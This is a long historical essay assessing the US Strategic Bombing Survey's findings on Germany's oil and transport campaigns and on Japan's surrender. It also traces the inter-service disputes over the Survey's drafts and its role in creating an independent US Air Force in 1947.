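This went on almost until the end of the war. It took 22 attacks, 6,552 bomber sorties and 18,328 tons of bombs to hold Leuna to an average of 9 percent of its capacity. That average is the useful measure of damage here, and it could not have been read from any single photograph. The Germans had put as many as 350,000 men to work repairing and dispersing the fuel plants, a greater effort than they had made for ball bearings. The difference was that the bombers left Schweinfurt alone for four months after October 1943 but never paused that long in attacking the oil plants.

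The effects went well beyond the fuel supply. To save fuel, the air force cut the final running-in of new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour and shortened pilot training again. The synthetic plants also made most of Germany's nitrogen, which was needed for explosives and fertilizer, and monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons to 20,000 during 1944. Farmers lost their share first, and once there was no more to take from them, munitions makers began to stretch the explosive in their shells with rock salt. Synthetic rubber output fell to about a sixth of its wartime peak, but the Survey found no sign that the shortage had limited the German army before the war ended.

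The shortage of gasoline plainly weakened German armored forces. In December 1944 the Germans attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel, counting on capturing Allied stocks, and lost many armored units when the tanks ran dry. In February and March 1945 they massed 1,200 tanks against the Soviet bridgehead at Baranov on the Vistula, but the tanks could not move for lack of gasoline, and the Soviets overran them.

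How much the bombing contributed is harder to settle, because other forces were at work at every step. The Romanian and Hungarian oil fields had supplied about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel in 1943, and the Soviet army took the Romanian fields in August 1944. The bombers could return to Leuna week after week only because Allied fighters had already beaten the German air force. Immobilizing tanks mattered only when an army arrived to capture them. Estimating how many weeks the oil campaign took off the war would require knowing how those 1,200 tanks would have fought with enough fuel, and that can't be learned from plant records.

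The Survey thought that the collapsing economy would have forced Germany's armies to stop fighting effectively within a few months, even without an invasion of Germany itself. That may well be right, but the directors conceded that the full effects of the collapse had not reached the front when Allied troops overran it. The case that the oil attacks did damage and had an effect is therefore very strong, but the case that they contributed to victory is strong only for the claim that they helped the Allied armies win sooner and with fewer losses.

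### Output compared with what?

Britain's assessment came from the British Bombing Survey Unit, a much smaller body than the American one. It gave the main credit for Germany's economic collapse to the attack on transport, and very little to the area bombing of cities, on which the RAF had spent most of its effort. Solly Zuckerman, the scientist who did most to shape the assessment, had campaigned in 1944 for bombing railways, so he was judging his own advice. The American directors had no such involvement in the railway plan and reached a similar conclusion. Their agreement gives Zuckerman's conclusion some support, but the two countries had shared their data, so errors in it could have affected both assessments.

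Later historians have mostly accepted the production figures but disagreed about what to compare them with. In *Why the Allies Won* (1995), Richard Overy argued that the rise in German output was the wrong test, because bombing limited how much Germany could produce and forced it to use guns, aircraft and labor to defend its own cities. Overy judged the campaigns' results more harshly in *The Bombing War* (2013). Adam Tooze applied a similar test to a single campaign in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006). German arms output had been rising steeply until the RAF attacked the Ruhr in the spring and summer of 1943. Tooze argues that the loss of steel and components then stopped the rise for months.

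The Survey had examined the same Ruhr campaign and found a modest loss of steel. Both findings can be true, because a 10 percent fall in steel is small compared with the previous year's output but large compared with the growth that Speer was counting on. Tooze's comparison is closer to what an assessor needs, but it assumes that growth would have continued without the bombing, even though arms booms also run into other limits.

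In *How the War Was Won* (2015), Phillips O'Brien pointed out that Germany and Japan put most of their war production into aircraft, ships and air defense rather than weapons for the land battle, and that they lost huge quantities of equipment before it reached a front. On this view, the fighters that puzzled the Survey in 1944 are more than a gap in the records. If they crashed because their pilots were half-trained, or sat on airfields without fuel, the air war had taken them out of the war as surely as bombing the factory would have. This is a persuasive correction to counting factory output, but it tends to favor air and sea power, since a rifle division uses far less industrial effort than an air force and may still decide a campaign.

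### Would Japan have surrendered anyway?

The Survey had much less written evidence to use in Japan. The Japanese had kept few industrial records and had destroyed many of those before the occupation, so investigators relied mostly on what people told them. They interrogated more than 700 officials, and the Urban Areas Division distributed questions to more than 8,000 industrial and civic leaders. Gentile notes that the division used the replies as its main source on the economies of Japanese cities.

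The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) estimates how much air attack reduced industrial output in 39 Japanese cities. By July 1945, plants with bomb damage were producing 27 percent of their 1944 peak, undamaged plants 54 percent, and all plants together 35 percent. The Survey took the gap between 54 and 35 percent as a cautious estimate of the output these cities had lost to air attack. Undamaged plants might have gained workers and materials from bombed ones, which would exaggerate the gap. But the raids had also kept the undamaged plants' workers at home and broken their supply lines, and the Survey judged that these losses at least offset the gains.

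The undamaged plants had still lost nearly half their output, mainly because the Allies had sunk most of Japan's merchant fleet. The Survey estimated that the loss of imports alone would have brought war production 40 to 50 percent below its peak by August 1945, even without any bombing of Japan's cities and industries. Most refineries had no oil, and the steel mills lacked ore. The Survey wrote that Japan's economy was "being destroyed twice over." The losses from bombing and from missing imports cannot simply be added together, because burning down a refinery that has no oil does the enemy little further harm.

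The Survey judged that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945, and in all probability before November 1, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet entry into the war, or any plan to invade. American forces were due to land on Kyushu on November 1, in an operation requiring about 767,000 troops. The Survey's claim implies that the blockade and conventional bombing would have been enough to force a surrender, but a ruined economy doesn't explain why a government surrenders on a particular day.

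There was a serious case for it. On June 20 the Emperor had told his six-member war council that Japan needed a plan to end the war at once. Before Hiroshima, three of the six were ready to accept unconditional surrender. The average diet had fallen to about 1,680 calories a day, from 2,000 before the war. American bombers had dropped 42,700 tons of bombs in July and planned to reach 115,000 tons a month, and their attack on the railways had barely begun. One Japanese general told the Survey that even if the army had thrown back an invasion, it could no longer have protected the people from extermination.

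The trouble comes from the Survey's own account of August. The army minister and the two chiefs of staff were holding out for better terms. After Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war, the council split exactly as before. The prime minister then used the fear of more atomic bombs to bring the Emperor directly into the discussion, and the Emperor decided to surrender. Without the bombs and the Soviet declaration, someone would have needed another reason to go to the Emperor. The burning of cities might eventually have provided one, but it had not done so since it began in March.

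The directors wrote that the testimony of surviving Japanese leaders supported their opinion. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946) lists some of the gaps in that testimony. Hideki Tojo, the prime minister until July 1944, and Shigenori Togo, the foreign minister at the surrender, were in custody awaiting trial, and the Survey could not question them. General Anami, the army minister who had opposed surrender, had killed himself. The Survey decided that an interview with the Emperor would be unproductive. Without having heard from any of these people, it thought that none of them would have changed the picture much.

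At least one important witness the Survey did interview disagreed. Prince Fumimaro Konoye was a former prime minister whom the Emperor had meant to send to Moscow to negotiate a peace. On November 9, 1945, Nitze asked him how long the war would have gone on without the atomic bomb. Konoye answered that it would probably have lasted all that year. Nitze asked whether it would have ended before November 1, and Konoye replied, "Probably would have lasted beyond that." D'Olier then asked a similar question, this time also assuming that the Soviets had not entered the war. Konoye said the army had dug itself into caves in the mountains, but that the Emperor would not have let the fighting go that far.

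Konoye was guessing too, and his answers do not rule out a surrender in late December, but they do contradict the Survey's claim that Japan would "in all probability" have surrendered before November 1. According to Gentile, testimony of this kind never reached the published reports, and most of the other interrogations gave the claim only tenuous support. Nitze wrote in his memoirs that he already expected a surrender by November when he first heard about the atomic bomb in July 1945, before he had interviewed anyone in Japan. That doesn't make him wrong. Gentile admits that he, too, started his research with a sense that the Survey had overlooked the threat of invasion, and his own service, the Army, carries out invasions.

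The Survey's divisions also disagreed with one another. The economic and transportation divisions found that the attack on shipping had virtually destroyed Japan's economy before the heaviest bombing began. The economic division added that bombing had determined when Japan surrendered. The study of cities concluded that Japan's defeat was certain before the urban raids started. The Morale Division found that low morale had been only one of several factors, and that people would have kept working and fighting if the Emperor had wanted them to. An appendix by Japanese scholars called the atomic bombs decisive for the country's leaders.

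About 70 percent of the B-29 bombers' tonnage had gone to cities. Gentile concludes that if those raids neither ruined the economy nor broke morale in a way that mattered, it is hard to see how conventional bombing forced the surrender. The Survey contains a partial answer, which is that raids that left workers obedient could still have convinced a few leaders that the army had failed in its basic duty. But tonnage and production figures cannot establish what those leaders were thinking, and the interviews gave mixed evidence.

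In the spring of 1946, D'Olier also asked President Truman to give the Survey access to Japanese diplomatic messages that American intelligence had intercepted during the war. Truman agreed within days, but the Survey's published conclusion about the surrender did not change.

Neither the AAF nor the Navy attacked this bold claim, though they fought fiercely over the Pacific reports. Because it treated the atomic bombs, Soviet entry and an invasion as unnecessary to Japan's surrender, the Navy could credit its blockade and the AAF its fire raids. Their rivalry was therefore no check on the claim, and the objection came from outside. In June 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the building of the atomic bomb, produced a report which held that the bomb had not won the war alone but had "most certainly ended it." Groves was in effect the bomb's operator, so his view deserves the same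 caution. The Survey's secretary wanted Groves's report held back for the time being, partly because publishing it together with the Survey's might confuse the public.

Most later arguments about Japan's surrender include a factor that Nitze excluded. Robert Pape, in *Bombing to Win* (1996), held that Japan's leaders gave in when the blockade and the Soviet attack made their plan for defending the home islands hopeless, and that civilian suffering had little influence on them. The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give Hiroshima more weight than the Soviet entry. *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* argues that the Soviet entry mattered more, and that the bombing of Nagasaki had little effect on the decision. The historian Barton Bernstein thinks a surrender before November 1, Nitze's date, might well have been possible without the atomic bombs, but in his scenario the United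 States softens its terms and waits for the Soviets to attack while the blockade and the bombing continue.

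## Writing the conclusions

The Survey's work on Germany filled more than 200 volumes, which few legislators were likely to read. The chairman's office therefore wrote an *Over-all Report*. D'Olier also wanted a shorter *Summary Report* that newspapers could print and "the man in the street" could follow, and by mid-November 1945 the Survey had printed 8,000 extra copies of it.

Officials quoted the summaries to Congress. That same month General Spaatz told the Senate Military Affairs Committee, in the *Summary Report*'s words, that Allied air power had been "decisive in the war in western Europe." Spaatz's biographer, whom Gentile cites, records that Spaatz claimed never to have read the Survey. In 1947 General Lauris Norstad of the AAF quoted to a House committee the Pacific summary's call for a "third establishment" beside the Army and the Navy. Both passages come from the closing pages,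 where the directors moved from assessing the bombing to advising what the country should do next.

### Judge Cabot's draft

When Galbraith and Ball returned to Washington in September 1945, they found that Charles Cabot, a judge who served as the Survey's secretary, had already drafted the chairman's report on Europe. They thought he had given the AAF unearned praise and passed over its failures, and they urged Henry Alexander, D'Olier's deputy, to have the report rewritten. Cabot, Perera and General Orvil Anderson, the head of military analysis, opposed them.

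Ball wrote that Cabot "rarely stirred out of London," had read little of the Survey's material, and wanted a public relations effort for "the birdmen." Nearly all the evidence for the quarrel is hostile testimony like this. Gentile found no record of the quarrel from 1945. The participants described it mostly in letters from 1949, when Harvard's Board of Overseers, to which Cabot belonged, was trying to deny Galbraith a professorship on the ground that he had been intellectually dishonest about the Survey. A draft from July 25, 1945, apparently Cabot's, does survive, and it presents air power's accomplishments "as an independent striking force." Gentile thinks the draft proves Galbraith right. It leans toward the AAF, but it predates the divisions' final reports, so it can't show how Cabot treated their findings in September.

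The two sides could accept the same production figures and still disagree about whether the raids had succeeded, because they judged the campaign against different aims. German aircraft output had risen after the raids on the factories, so Galbraith called those raids disappointing. Anderson answered that the AAF had beaten the German air force in the air, which left the bombers free to attack everything else. Perera later argued in his memoirs that the AAF had been preparing for the invasion, not trying to destroy industry, and that the raids had succeeded because they weakened the forces that would resist it.

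Perera also had his own record to defend. In early 1944 his target committee had dropped German transportation from its primary targets and recommended aircraft and ball-bearing plants, the reverse of what Galbraith's findings favored. As evidence that Perera was inconsistent, Gentile cites his statement to new Survey staff in December 1944 that American air power was meant to strike "directly against the industrial heart of the enemy." This makes the memoir less credible but doesn't weaken Anderson's argument, which rests on the German air force's losses.

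Galbraith's division also concluded that the early raids had helped Speer, which the airmen found hard to accept. The stress of the raids, it wrote, let him "mobilize the energies of the population" and force new procedures on a reluctant bureaucracy. The division did not extend this conclusion to the much heavier bombing of 1944. Galbraith's memoirs later implied that the report had laid out the "disastrous failure" of strategic bombing, but the report credited the attack on transportation, together with other causes, with breaking the German war economy.

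### What "decisive" meant

Galbraith won most of the argument. He wrote the larger part of both chairman's reports, and their main findings match those of his division. But both reports end with an identical section on "signposts" for the future, which his division's report lacks. In that section the directors twice called Allied air power decisive, while conceding that the Allies might have used it better.

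Gentile reasonably infers that this ending was Anderson's doing. In an interview on August 22, Anderson had said, "You can never solve a war by past historic examples." He wanted the Survey to write for the future, and he feared that the older services would otherwise turn air power back into a supporting arm.

The directors never defined "decisive." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Was Decisive* (2009) reprints the passage, and the sentences after the famous one are more modest. Air power won completely in the air. At sea it worked with naval power to end the submarine threat. On land it helped the Allied armies and made the invasion possible, and it brought the German economy close to collapse. This supports the claim that the Allies needed air power to win, but not that air power could have won alone. A senator who heard only the first sentence could have understood it to mean either.

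Some of the directors had already tried to define "decisive" and failed. On June 9, 1945, they met the Joint Target Group, which analyzed targets in Japan for the Joint Chiefs. Norstad asked whether losing oil, transportation or both would have weakened Germany so much that it had to quit. Alexander replied that decisive "doesn't mean that completely," since there were still men in the bushes with rifles. He thought the attack on oil had been decisive, while Ball thought the attack on transportation would have been decisive without the one on oil. When another general asked whether everything else had been unnecessary, Anderson said it had been "almost unnecessary."

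The *Summary Report* also applied "decisive" to two different things. The body of the report calls the attack on transportation the decisive blow to the German economy, a claim about effect that the division studies support. The signposts call air power decisive in the war. This is a claim about contribution, and supporting it requires the comparison with armies and navies that the Survey's planners had set aside. The directors then added that the importance of the air was among the facts that "must govern the place accorded airpower" in national defense. They had warned near the beginning that all conclusions from Europe were "subject to change," but Spaatz could quote the later sentence without the warning.

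### Anderson's case and Ofstie's case

President Truman asked the Survey to study every kind of air attack on Japan and to report to the Navy as well as the War Department. Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie ran the Survey's Naval Analysis Division, while Anderson stayed in charge of military analysis. The two men had disagreed about air power since 1925, when the Army court-martialed the airman Billy Mitchell over his public campaign for an independent air force. Anderson testified that Mitchell was right. Ofstie told a presidential board that air power "does not exist absolutely" but only with forces that can cooperate with it or carry it.

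By 1946 Anderson was arguing that a country no longer had to defeat armies to win a war, because "It can be won by defeating an economy." He held that only air power could strike an economy directly, so it had become the primary weapon and should dictate the structure of the armed forces, with ground and sea forces in supporting roles.

Ofstie argued that the Navy's campaigns, which relied heavily on carrier aircraft, had brought the United States "within striking range of the Japanese homeland," and that there would have been no victory without those campaigns. He saw air power as one part of a combined effort, and he couldn't see how the Survey's work led to a separate air department.

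The shipping figures undercut Anderson's second step, because they show that submarines also attacked an economy directly and with great success. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted 8.9 million tons of Japanese merchant shipping sunk or put out of action, and attributed 54.7 percent of it to submarines. Carrier planes accounted for 16.3 percent, Army land-based planes for 10.2 percent, and mines, most of which B-29s had dropped, for 9.3 percent.

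Ofstie's premise is sound. The B-29s that burned Japan's cities flew from islands that American forces had taken with carrier support. This shows that the bombers needed the Navy to get within range, but not who should command them once they were there.

### Nitze's drafts, March to July 1946

Nitze complained that he "had to write every word of the damn document" while both services pressed him. He seems to have finished a first draft of the Pacific summary on March 12, 1946, and probably wrote five more before the Survey published it on July 1. Gentile compared the versions and found three main changes:

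| Subject | Drafts of March 1946 | Published report |
|---|---|---|
| High-level bombing of moving ships | So inaccurate that the results were disappointing | This criticism is gone, though a milder one remains |
| Carrier aircraft | The United States had underestimated their ability to neutralize Japan's land-based aircraft | This sentence is gone |
| A separate air service | Less important than redesigning the forces for the atomic bomb and other modern weapons | The country should have an equal "third establishment" |

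Gentile treats the first two changes as favors to the AAF, but he overstates them. The published report still concedes that Americans had "overestimated" high-level attack on maneuvering ships. It also credits Navy and Marine aircraft with sinking about 625,000 tons of Japan's larger warships, against 55,000 tons for Army aircraft. Gentile cites the drafts themselves, but he also relies on a comparison that Admiral Arleigh Burke prepared for Ofstie in 1949, when Burke was looking for signs of bias during a later fight with the Air Force.

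The third change matters much more. In one March draft, Nitze wanted Congress to reorganize the armed forces but ranked air independence below preparing for new weapons. In another, he appears to have bracketed that sentence and replaced it with a proposal for a "third establishment" inside a unified department. At about the same time, Anderson sent him suggested conclusions, warning of grave danger unless the country created an independent air service. The paper is unsigned and undated (Gentile attributes it to Anderson partly by its style), so nobody can say whether it prompted the change.

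Ofstie wrote his objections to the April draft in its margins. Where Nitze blamed the incomplete integration of the Pacific command on the country's prewar military organization, Ofstie wrote "nonsense." He saw that the text was leading up to a recommendation for an independent air force and asked, "why not say so." His main objection was that the recommendation was "totally unsupported by the work of the Survey" and unrelated to the president's directive.

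He was wrong about the directive, since the published foreword lists planning for the future armed forces among the Survey's purposes. He was largely right about the lack of support, because the Survey had studied ships, cities, morale and industry but had made no comparable study of how to organize a defense department. The directors pointed out that the Pacific had no single American commander and that rivalry between Japan's army and navy had hurt its war effort. But they also judged that American theater commanders had largely achieved coordination "in all major respects." Even a strong case for unity of command would not have justified a third service, because adding one gives the people at the top another organization to coordinate.

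The published text recommended "an equal and coordinate position for a third establishment," which would be responsible for defending against long-range attack and for strategic attack by airplane or guided missile, and would also have most other air units. The Navy would keep its carrier aircraft, and both older services would keep the land-based planes that worked better under them. Gentile concludes that the AAF's interests won out, which is true of the principle of a third service, but Anderson had wanted more. Ten days later he wrote to the secretary of war that the report "perceives the truth" without developing it, and he asked for a Department of Air that would also include naval aviation.

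### Who could stop a report

Nitze, Anderson, Ofstie and General Grandison Gardner of the AAF all had to approve each Pacific report before the Survey could publish it. In February 1946 Ofstie's division drafted *The Air Effort against Japan*, a general account which claimed that the Navy had played "the principal as well as the deciding part." Norstad objected that it presented a biased history of carrier aviation as a history of the whole air war. Nitze judged it neither impartial nor accurate, and the Survey didn't publish it.

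Ofstie did get a calmer book published, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Campaigns of the Pacific War* (1946), which narrates the major naval battles. A representative of Anderson's division agreed to the final changes. The division also produced its own volumes on single commands, such as the Survey's *The Fifth Air Force in the War Against Japan* (1947), which opens with a notice limiting its conclusions to the material it covers.

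Anderson submitted his own general account in late 1946, after the Survey had closed except for a small administrative staff. On Christmas Eve, Nitze told the staff not to publish it, and D'Olier agreed "100%." The Survey had rejected the Navy's general account and promised Ofstie it would reject the AAF's too.

Early in 1947 Anderson tried again with *Air Campaigns of the Pacific War*, in which he claimed that air power had dominated warfare in the air, at sea and on the ground, and that it could force a nation to surrender without an invasion. Ofstie called the draft a "vicious and deliberate attempt to discredit the entire naval service." Nitze assured him that the Survey would not publish it unless the two services agreed. Ofstie met two of Anderson's assistants at a Washington hotel on March 14. They did not agree, and Ofstie assumed the matter was closed.

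The Government Printing Office published the book in July 1947 as an official Survey report. Ofstie's assistant, Captain G. W. Anderson, suggested retitling it "Everyone's Out of Step but Orville." In September, Navy Secretary James Forrestal sent D'Olier a letter, drafted by Ofstie, demanding that he suppress and disavow the book. Nitze telephoned D'Olier and learned that D'Olier had overruled him in the spring. D'Olier said he had wanted to save Nitze embarrassment.

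MacIsaac's history of the Survey portrays D'Olier as a fair mediator, but Gentile concludes that D'Olier sided with Anderson, and the evidence favors Gentile. D'Olier may have felt that the AAF deserved a general volume because the Navy had one in print, but he let Anderson's book skip the review that Ofstie's had gone through. It came too late to influence that summer's unification law much, but it kept its official status. The Online Books Page, a library catalog, still lists it under the Survey's name.

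### Tracing a conclusion to its evidence

Anyone comparing drafts should check whether a claim changed or only moved. Between March and April, Nitze moved his sentence about Japan's early surrender from the conclusions to the end of the historical narrative. Burke thought the move made the atomic bomb look more important. Gentile read the sentence in both places and found no such effect. The "third establishment" passage is a better reason for suspicion, because Nitze reversed an order of priorities after the Survey had finished collecting evidence in Japan. He may have thought harder about it, but new findings from the field can't explain the change.

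Drafts are often secret, but a reader without them can still look for the study behind each conclusion. For example, the European summary's criticism that the Allies had neglected power stations can be traced to a Utilities Division report, which relied on interviews with the Germans who ran the plants. A reader can ask whether those men were in a position to know. The call for a third establishment can be traced to a few paragraphs about command in the Pacific, but not to any study of how a separate air service would perform.

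It also helps to know who could block a report, and who could still release one after the staff had left. The Survey's rule of approval kept Ofstie's partisan history out of print and delayed Anderson's, but it didn't ensure that readers of the summary saw Ofstie's objections. Congress saw how the drafts had changed only because he produced them at a hearing in 1947, nearly a year after publication. With a short printed dissent, legislators would have known from the start which recommendation one of the Survey's division heads considered unsupported.

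## How far the Survey helped create an independent Air Force

By the time Ofstie showed Congress the changing drafts in June 1947, airmen had been quoting the Survey to legislators for a year and a half. Weeks later, a law made the Air Force a separate service. The Survey may have contributed to that result, but people also quote reports to support what they have already decided. It cannot have persuaded anyone who committed himself to a separate Air Force before it existed, so the dates of those commitments help show how much influence it had.

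### Decisions and reports in order

Because the AAF's wartime powers were temporary, the argument about what should replace them began early. *The Struggle for Air Force Independence, 1943-1947* (Wolk 1997) follows it from the spring of 1944, when a House committee held hearings on postwar organization. Robert Lovett, the assistant secretary of war for air, told the committee that future wars would need ground, sea and air forces under one combined staff. The House committee thought it wrong to legislate in the middle of a war, but that May the Joint Chiefs appointed a special committee, which spent ten months on the question and interviewed commanders in Washington and the main theaters of war.

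On April 11, 1945, the special committee recommended a single defense department with an air force equal to the Army and the Navy. Of its two admirals, Richardson dissented and Malcolm Schoeffel signed. The Survey's findings could not have influenced the committee, because the Survey's teams were still collecting records in Germany and its directors would not question Speer for another six weeks.

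| Date | Political decision | The Survey at that time |
|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | Roosevelt's emergency order puts the AAF on a level with the Army's ground and supply forces | Does not exist |
| April–May 1944 | A House committee postpones legislation; the Joint Chiefs appoint their special committee | AAF officers are planning it |
| April 11, 1945 | The special committee recommends a coequal air force | Teams are collecting evidence in Germany |
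| October 17–December 19, 1945 | The Senate Military Affairs Committee opens hearings on two unification bills; Truman then asks Congress for a single department and a coequal air force | The European summary, dated September 30, is available; investigators are working in Japan |
| March–June 1946 | The AAF sets up its Strategic, Tactical and Air Defense Commands; Truman rules on the main disputes between the services on June 15 | Nitze is redrafting the Pacific summary |
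| July 1946–January 1947 | The services negotiate and reach agreement on January 16 | The Pacific summary appears on July 1, 1946 |
| February–July 1947 | Truman sends Congress the bill on February 27; both houses hold hearings; he signs the Act on July 26 | Anderson's *Air Campaigns of the Pacific War* appears in July |

Truman lost patience after the Senate committee heard weeks of testimony without agreeing on a bill, and he publicly committed himself to an independent air force in his message of December 19, 1945. Nitze did not finish even a first draft of the Survey's Pacific summary until the following March.

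The Navy still resisted. In May 1946 Truman gave Secretary of War Robert Patterson and Navy Secretary Forrestal until the end of the month to settle their differences. They agreed on eight points, including a central intelligence agency, but not on whether to have a single department, who should control which aircraft, or what should happen to the Marines. On June 15 Truman told them there would be one department and three coequal services. The Survey published its call for a "third establishment" sixteen days later.

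That July the Joint Chiefs asked General Norstad and Vice Admiral Forrest Sherman to draft a plan both services could accept. Sherman had replaced a more combative admiral and did not oppose a separate air force. The bill Truman sent to Congress in February 1947 grew out of their work.

### The case that the Survey mattered

Witnesses on both sides of the 1945 Senate hearings invoked the Survey. Spaatz quoted its word "decisive," and General James Doolittle cited a Survey study of bomb damage in more than forty Japanese cities. Doolittle told the senators that the Navy had made an invasion of Japan possible and the ground forces could have made it succeed, but the B-29 "made it unnecessary." Vice Admiral Dewitt Ramsey, speaking for the Navy, said the Survey would show how sailors had doomed Japan's hopes of conquest long before Hiroshima. The Survey was still at work in Japan, so Ramsey was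 partly predicting its findings.

Norstad quoted the "third establishment" passage in June 1947 while speaking to the House Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments. Representative W. J. Dorn, a member of the committee, put the same passage into the hearing record. Dorn had also obtained unpublished interrogations of German and Japanese leaders, who praised strategic bombing and thought their own countries would have done better with an independent strategic air force. These leaders were in enemy hands and had reasons to compliment the victors' methods. Germany had also fought the whole war with a separate air force, so its leaders' regrets are evidence that they missed having long-range bombers, but not that a separate service would have built them.

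The most direct claim for the Survey's influence comes from D'Olier. In late July 1947, in a passage Gentile quotes, he told Nitze that Patterson had said "repeatedly after many hearings our Report had been mentioned," especially its insistence on unification. This account is secondhand, and D'Olier was promoting the Survey. He had sent both summaries to all forty-eight state commanders of the American Legion. Patterson himself had argued for a single department on grounds of economy, so he did not need the Survey to convince him. His remark is decent evidence that people talked about the Survey, but he did not name anyone whose mind it had changed.

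A stronger argument is that the Survey may have helped by removing an obstacle, even if it converted nobody. Admiral King, the head of the Navy, complained that the Joint Chiefs' committee had assumed the need for a separate air force, which he called "perhaps the matter on which there is the greatest question." He and Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, held that the burden of proof lay with the people who wanted change. A report by civilians that called air power decisive gave the airmen support beyond their own word. Had D'Olier reported instead that strategic bombing had failed, the Navy would surely have cited that finding in the hearings.

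### Commitments that came first

The airmen's most valuable ally was Eisenhower, who became the Army's chief of staff in November 1945. According to Wolk, Spaatz knew that Eisenhower's support would virtually assure a separate air force. Eisenhower told the Senate that "no sane officer of any arm" would oppose independence. He based his argument on his experience in Normandy, where aircraft were used largely for purposes other than the attacks on German industry that the Survey had mainly studied.

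General Marshall had wanted a single department for years, and in the autumn of 1945 a committee he had appointed under General Lawton Collins drew up a plan for one that included an independent air force. The plan built on the special committee's report from April.

Truman later recalled that he became president strongly convinced that the "antiquated defense setup" had to change. He had already argued for unification in an article in *Collier's* magazine, so this was probably not just hindsight. He had also seen waste and duplication firsthand while chairing a Senate investigation into the defense program. His message to Congress emphasized Pearl Harbor, where he thought divided command had contributed to the disaster, and the problems caused by letting each service plan alone. He also asked for parity for air power, pointing out that the wartime commands had already granted it in practice.

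Even a report written for the Navy accepted the airmen's main demand. Forrestal had asked his friend Ferdinand Eberstadt, a former vice chairman of the War Production Board, whether a coordinating agency would be better than a single department. On September 25, 1945, Eberstadt advised against a single department and proposed separate departments of War, Navy and Air, coordinated by committees. Forrestal declined to endorse a separate air force, but the idea had gained acceptance among the Navy's friends five days before the date on the Survey's European summary.

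The atomic bomb let the airmen argue for air power without relying on the results of bombing Germany. Spaatz told the senators in 1945 that distance had shrunk, that coasts and seas had lost their old value for defense, and that atomic energy would add to the change. He later acknowledged that one atomic bomb could do the work of about 200 planeloads of ordinary bombs. If so, a single aircraft might matter enormously in the next war, regardless of what hundreds had failed to do at Schweinfurt.

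But the bomb cannot explain the earliest commitments any better than the Survey can, because the Joint Chiefs' committee reported four months before Hiroshima. The bomb also made it harder for the Air Force to argue that it needed seventy groups of aircraft. In early 1948 General Hoyt Vandenberg, soon to succeed Spaatz as the Air Force's chief of staff, assured a congressional board that the seventy-group plan rested on conventional bombs alone. Gentile's explanation is that Congress might ask why the Air Force needed so many planes if one could do the work of 200.

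When Ofstie testified about the drafts, he was attacking one piece of support for a compromise that Forrestal, his own civilian chief, had backed for five months. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on June 5, and the bill later passed. Its passage despite his testimony suggests that it did not need the Survey, but a legislator who had taken the Survey seriously could also have heard Ofstie, allowed for naval bias, and voted for the bill.

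### Cause or justification?

The chronology suggests that the Survey mostly justified a decision people had already made. Truman, Marshall and Eisenhower all backed a separate air force before the Pacific summary appeared, and the Joint Chiefs' special committee did so before the Survey had published anything. The European summary came out early enough to influence Truman's message of December 1945, but the special committee's report already contained the main points of his proposal.

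The Survey's best-known users were not open-minded readers either. Spaatz claimed he had never read it. Norstad was defending a bill he had helped negotiate, and by September 1945 he was overseeing the AAF's own draft legislation. When Arnold's historians gave the AAF an unfavorable report in 1944, its leaders kept their theory and still wanted independence. An unfavorable report from D'Olier would probably have changed their tactics more than their aim.

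Dates are less useful for judging the Survey's influence on people who had no fixed position. Nineteen months passed between Truman's message and the Act, and some legislators must have made up their minds during that time. To show that the Survey persuaded one of them, a historian would need evidence such as a letter in which a senator expressed doubt before reading the summary and a later one in which he gave the summary as his reason for supporting the bill. There are no roll calls to study, because both houses passed the bill by voice vote. Testimony that only quotes the Survey is weak evidence, because a witness who was already convinced could quote the same sentence as one whom the Survey had persuaded.

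The Survey's influence might also show in changes to the bill, and one change came at about the right time. In June 1946 Truman decided to give the Air Force the land-based planes used for naval reconnaissance, hunting submarines and protecting shipping. Two weeks later the Survey's Pacific summary proposed leaving the older services the land-based planes that worked better under them. By January 1947 Norstad and Sherman had agreed that the Navy would keep these missions.

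The Survey might have encouraged that retreat, but bargaining explains it without the Survey. The Navy had been demanding these aircraft all along, and Truman badly wanted an agreement that the Navy would support. The negotiators' working papers could overturn this explanation if they showed that Norstad or Sherman used the Survey's proposal to win the other over.

### What each service received

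Truman signed the Act aboard his official plane on July 26, 1947, and the Air Force began operating as a separate service on September 18, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *National Security Act Sections 207-209*. The new service received its own department and secretary. It took over aviation "not otherwise assigned," meaning whatever the other services had not kept, and was to prepare for "prompt and sustained offensive and defensive air operations."

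The declaration of policy in U.S. Congress' *National Security Act, 1947* (1947) placed both naval aviation and the Marine Corps inside the Navy Department. The Navy kept its carrier aircraft, its land-based planes and the air transport essential to its operations, along with general responsibility for naval reconnaissance, antisubmarine warfare and the protection of shipping. The Marines had their own aircraft, and the Army could keep the aviation that formed part of its ground forces. Doolittle had asked in November 1946 why the country needed two air forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that General Ira Eaker, the AAF's deputy commander, noted that the law had legitimized four.

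Naval leaders had wanted Congress to write the services' missions into the law in detail. Eisenhower and Spaatz objected that a president needs to be able to reassign missions as circumstances change. Congress protected naval aviation and the Marines by name, but Truman assigned the strategic air force to the airmen in an executive order he signed the same day as the Act. The order and the Act differed slightly, and each service preferred the text that favored it. The order let the Navy fly transport planes only for its own administration and on routes of sole interest to it, whereas the Act allowed any air transport essential to naval operations.

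Unification was much weaker than the AAF and the Army had hoped. The new Secretary of Defense could set general policy and supervise the budget, but the service secretaries kept every power that the Act did not expressly give him. They could also appeal to the president after informing the Secretary of Defense. Patterson's reported compliment is therefore rather odd, because he singled out the Survey's insistence on unification, the part of the program on which Congress gave the least.

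Truman wanted Patterson as the first Secretary of Defense, but Patterson declined, so Forrestal, who had fought to keep the office weak, had to make this arrangement work. From March 11 to 14, 1948, Forrestal met the Joint Chiefs at Key West, Florida, to decide "who does what with what weapons." *The Key West Agreement*, an encyclopedia article, explains that the services kept their primary functions of land, sea and air warfare and each received "collateral" functions, tasks in which it would assist another service. The resulting paper replaced Truman's executive order.

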